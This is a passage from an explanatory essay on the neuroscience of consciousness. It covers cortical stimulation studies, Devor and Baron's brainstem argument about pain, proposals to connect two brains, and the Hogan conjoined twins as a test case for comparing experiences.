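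Patients commonly see flashes when surgeons stimulate the visual cortex, hear sounds when they stimulate the auditory cortex, and feel tingling when they stimulate the area for touch. Some effects are more specific. In 2008 Dona Murphey and colleagues stimulated a colour-selective site in one patient's brain. The site had responded most strongly to blue and purple images, and the patient saw a bluish purple. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a face-selective area in another patient, who said that the face of the person in front of him had changed into someone else's.

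In the experiment with the colour-selective site, the recording predicted the colour that the patient saw when the site was stimulated. This supports the view that activity there, or in areas it drives, determines which colour this patient sees. To test a similarity structure, researchers would need many such sites in the same person, so that they could check whether stimulating sites with similar responses produces similar colours.

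Such tests are rarely possible because surgeons place electrodes where patients need them. Magnetic and electrical stimulation from outside the head is safer but affects large areas, according to Nautilus' *The search for where consciousness lives in the brain*. Focused ultrasound can reach smaller targets deep in the brain without surgery. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology plan to use it first on the visual cortex and later on the frontal cortex, according to MIT SHASS's *This new tool could tell us how consciousness works*.

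### The argument from the rarity of pain

Stimulating the cortex rarely causes pain. The neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron used this fact in 2026 to argue that consciousness originates in the brainstem, which connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, and Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, describe their case, which builds on a 2022 paper by the same two researchers, *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*. It runs roughly as follows:

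1. If the cortex produces an experience, stimulating the right part of it should bring that experience about, as happens with lights and sounds.
2. Stimulating the cortex hardly ever produces pain, even in areas that respond to painful events, and epileptic seizures rarely begin with pain.
3. Damage to those areas does not abolish pain. One patient with extensive damage there still felt it fully.
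4. So pain probably arises below the cortex.
5. Pain is a clear case of conscious experience, so the cortex is not necessary for consciousness.

An evolutionary argument supports the conclusion. Baron, Minert and Devor (2025) point out in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* that an animal needs a lot of computation to recognise an object by sight, but pain's message to fight or flee is available as soon as the signal reaches the central nervous system.

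The second step is less secure than it looks, because a low overall rate of pain is what we would expect if pain depends on a small area. In 2012 Laure Mazzola and colleagues reviewed 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients with electrodes deep in the cortex. Only 1.4% caused pain, but those were concentrated in the posterior insula and neighbouring tissue, which Penfield could seldom reach. If 5% of the electrodes were in such an area and stimulation there caused pain 28% of the time, the overall rate would be 0.05 × 0.28 = 1.4%. Devor and Baron can reply that most stimulations even in the insula cause no pain, whereas stimulating the visual cortex produces flashes much more reliably.

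Pain might also require a pattern across several areas, which a current at one point cannot reproduce. In the three-voxel example of Wager's pain signature, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, activity of (1, 1, 1) gave a response of 0.6, and only a response above 1.4 counted as pain. Doubling the activity in the first voxel raises the response only to 1.1, and doubling all three only to 1.2. The signature correlates with pain and may not cause it, but the example shows how the cortex could produce pain but rarely do so when a surgeon stimulates it.

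The evidence from the brainstem is also ambiguous. In 2001 Devor's laboratory injected tiny amounts of anaesthetic into part of the brainstem in rats, which became unresponsive. Most neuroscientists accept that consciousness depends on the brainstem. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* describes the alternative view that the deep brain only powers the cortex. Cutting the power to a television makes the picture disappear, even though the picture does not appear in the power cable. Stimulating the human midbrain can cause pain, but this does not show that the midbrain produces the experience, since stimulating a nerve in the arm can also cause pain.

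Some children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cortex, recognise familiar people and seem to show joy or pain. Starr notes that behaviour alone cannot establish what they experience, but these children make it harder to assume that consciousness requires the cortex.

The argument matters mainly for comparisons between species. Fish have a brainstem, as all vertebrates do, but nothing quite like the human cortex. In a commentary on whether fish feel pain, Devor argued that the human evidence is too uncertain to rule out fish pain just because fish lack a cortex. He is right, but a shared brainstem does not show that a fish's pain feels like ours or how strong it is.

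The argument is less relevant to whether Ann and Ben see the same red, because Devor and Baron are mainly concerned with the basic feeling of being a conscious observer. They accept that the cortex supplies detailed information about sights and sounds, so even if the brainstem makes Ann conscious, researchers might still have to look at her visual cortex to find out which colour she sees.

### Joining two brains

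Each intervention so far has changed one person's brain, and that person has compared the results. In 1997, V. S. Ramachandran and William Hirstein proposed a way to compare two people's experiences. They imagined a scientist who has no working cones but whose brain could process colour if it received the right signals. Someone with normal vision cannot explain red to her in words. They suggested running a cable of nerve fibres from the colour areas of that person's brain to hers, so that she might see the colour without her eyes. They concluded that experiences are private only because people normally have to translate them into language.

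The usual objection is that the receiver would have their own experience, produced by their own brain. If the cable ran from Ann to Ben, Ben would learn what his brain does with Ann's signals, not what Ann experiences. The cable would copy some of the activity in Ann's brain, but everything else that might affect the experience would still be Ben's.

In his 2012 book *Mindmelding*, Hirstein replied by moving the connection. He distinguished the areas towards the back of the brain that hold conscious sensory content from the prefrontal areas that attend to it and use it. In his version, fibres from Ann's sensory areas lead to Ben's prefrontal cortex. Ann's experience stays in her brain, and Ben becomes aware of it there, without making a copy, in much the way he is normally aware of his own.

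Whether this works depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If local activity in the sensory areas is enough for an experience, Ann's experience of red may be complete before Ben's prefrontal cortex receives anything, and Hirstein's reply is plausible. If a content becomes conscious only when a network broadcasts it, as workspace theory holds, Ben's experience begins when his own network broadcasts it. Integrated information theory implies that two conscious systems cannot overlap, so as engineers strengthened the connection, Ann and Ben would remain separate until a single subject replaced them both.

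*When Two Become One* calls that last possibility a mind merger, in which distinct minds combine into one. This would defeat the purpose, because the merged subject might see a vivid red, but neither Ann nor Ben would remain to say whether it was like their own.

Part of the objection does not matter for comparison, because Ben can have an experience of his own that is exactly like Ann's, just as two prints of a photograph can look the same. Whether the connection preserves what the experience is like depends on the wiring. Suppose red goes with firing rates of (10, 20) in Ann's brain. If the engineers cross two fibres, Ben's brain receives (20, 10), which may go with green in him. If they try to avoid this by connecting the cells that respond most to red things in Ann to the cells that do so in Ben, Ben would see whatever he normally sees when he looks at red things, whether or not Ann sees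 the same.

Hirstein's version has the same problem, because the fibres have to end somewhere in Ben's prefrontal cortex. Hirstein can reply that the wiring affects only how Ben judges the experience, since its quality stays in Ann's sensory areas. If so, the wiring might make Ben misjudge Ann's red, and his report would not establish how her red compares with his.

### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins born in Canada in 2006, are the closest real case. Their skulls and brains are connected. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, described a "thalamic bridge", a band of tissue that seems to join one girl's thalamus to the other's. Since the thalamus passes sensory signals to the cortex, the bridge might carry sensations between the twins. Much of the public evidence comes from a 2011 *New York Times Magazine* article by Susan Dominus.

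| Type of evidence | What people reported | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Medical observation | Scans showed the apparent bridge | A scan of anatomy does not show which signals cross |
| A journalist's observation | Krista gulped a drink, and Tatiana, who was not drinking, touched her chest and said "whoa" | Tatiana could hear her sister and feel her move |
| Family testimony | Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, tried to scrape it off her tongue when only Krista was eating it | Relatives could not rule out smell or other cues |
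| Medical test | Doctors covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light at the other, and recorded a response from the first girl's head | They did not publish the results, and the electrodes may have picked up the other girl's brain activity |

The family also said that each girl could see through the other's eyes. The reports come from different people and fit the anatomy, which makes it likely that some sensory information passes between the twins. But the test with the flashing light was not a controlled experiment on what either girl saw, so philosophers who discuss the case have had to rely on journalism and documentary films.

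In a better test, an experimenter would cover Tatiana's eyes and show Krista one of four coloured cards, chosen at random, while someone who could not see the card recorded Tatiana's answer. The twins would have to stay silent and still between answers. Guessing would give about five correct answers in 20 trials, and the probability of guessing 12 or more correctly is below one in a thousand. Success would show that Tatiana receives information about colour from Krista's eyes. She might still experience this information as a hunch, or as a colour that her own brain produces.

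The experimenter could then ask Tatiana whether a red card looks the same through Krista's eyes as through her own, a question no one else can answer. If she said that it looked greener through Krista's, the route through Krista's brain would make some difference to what she sees. If she said that it looked the same, that might be because the twins' brains grew up together. The twins have often looked at the same objects at the same time, so each brain could have learned to treat the two signals as equivalent.

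The twins' case bears more directly than any other on comparing two people's experiences, but even the ketchup story has two explanations. The taste may feel the same to both girls, with only Krista enjoying it, or the same signal may produce a different taste in each girl. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether Tatiana has access to Krista's experience or only to the signals that produce it.
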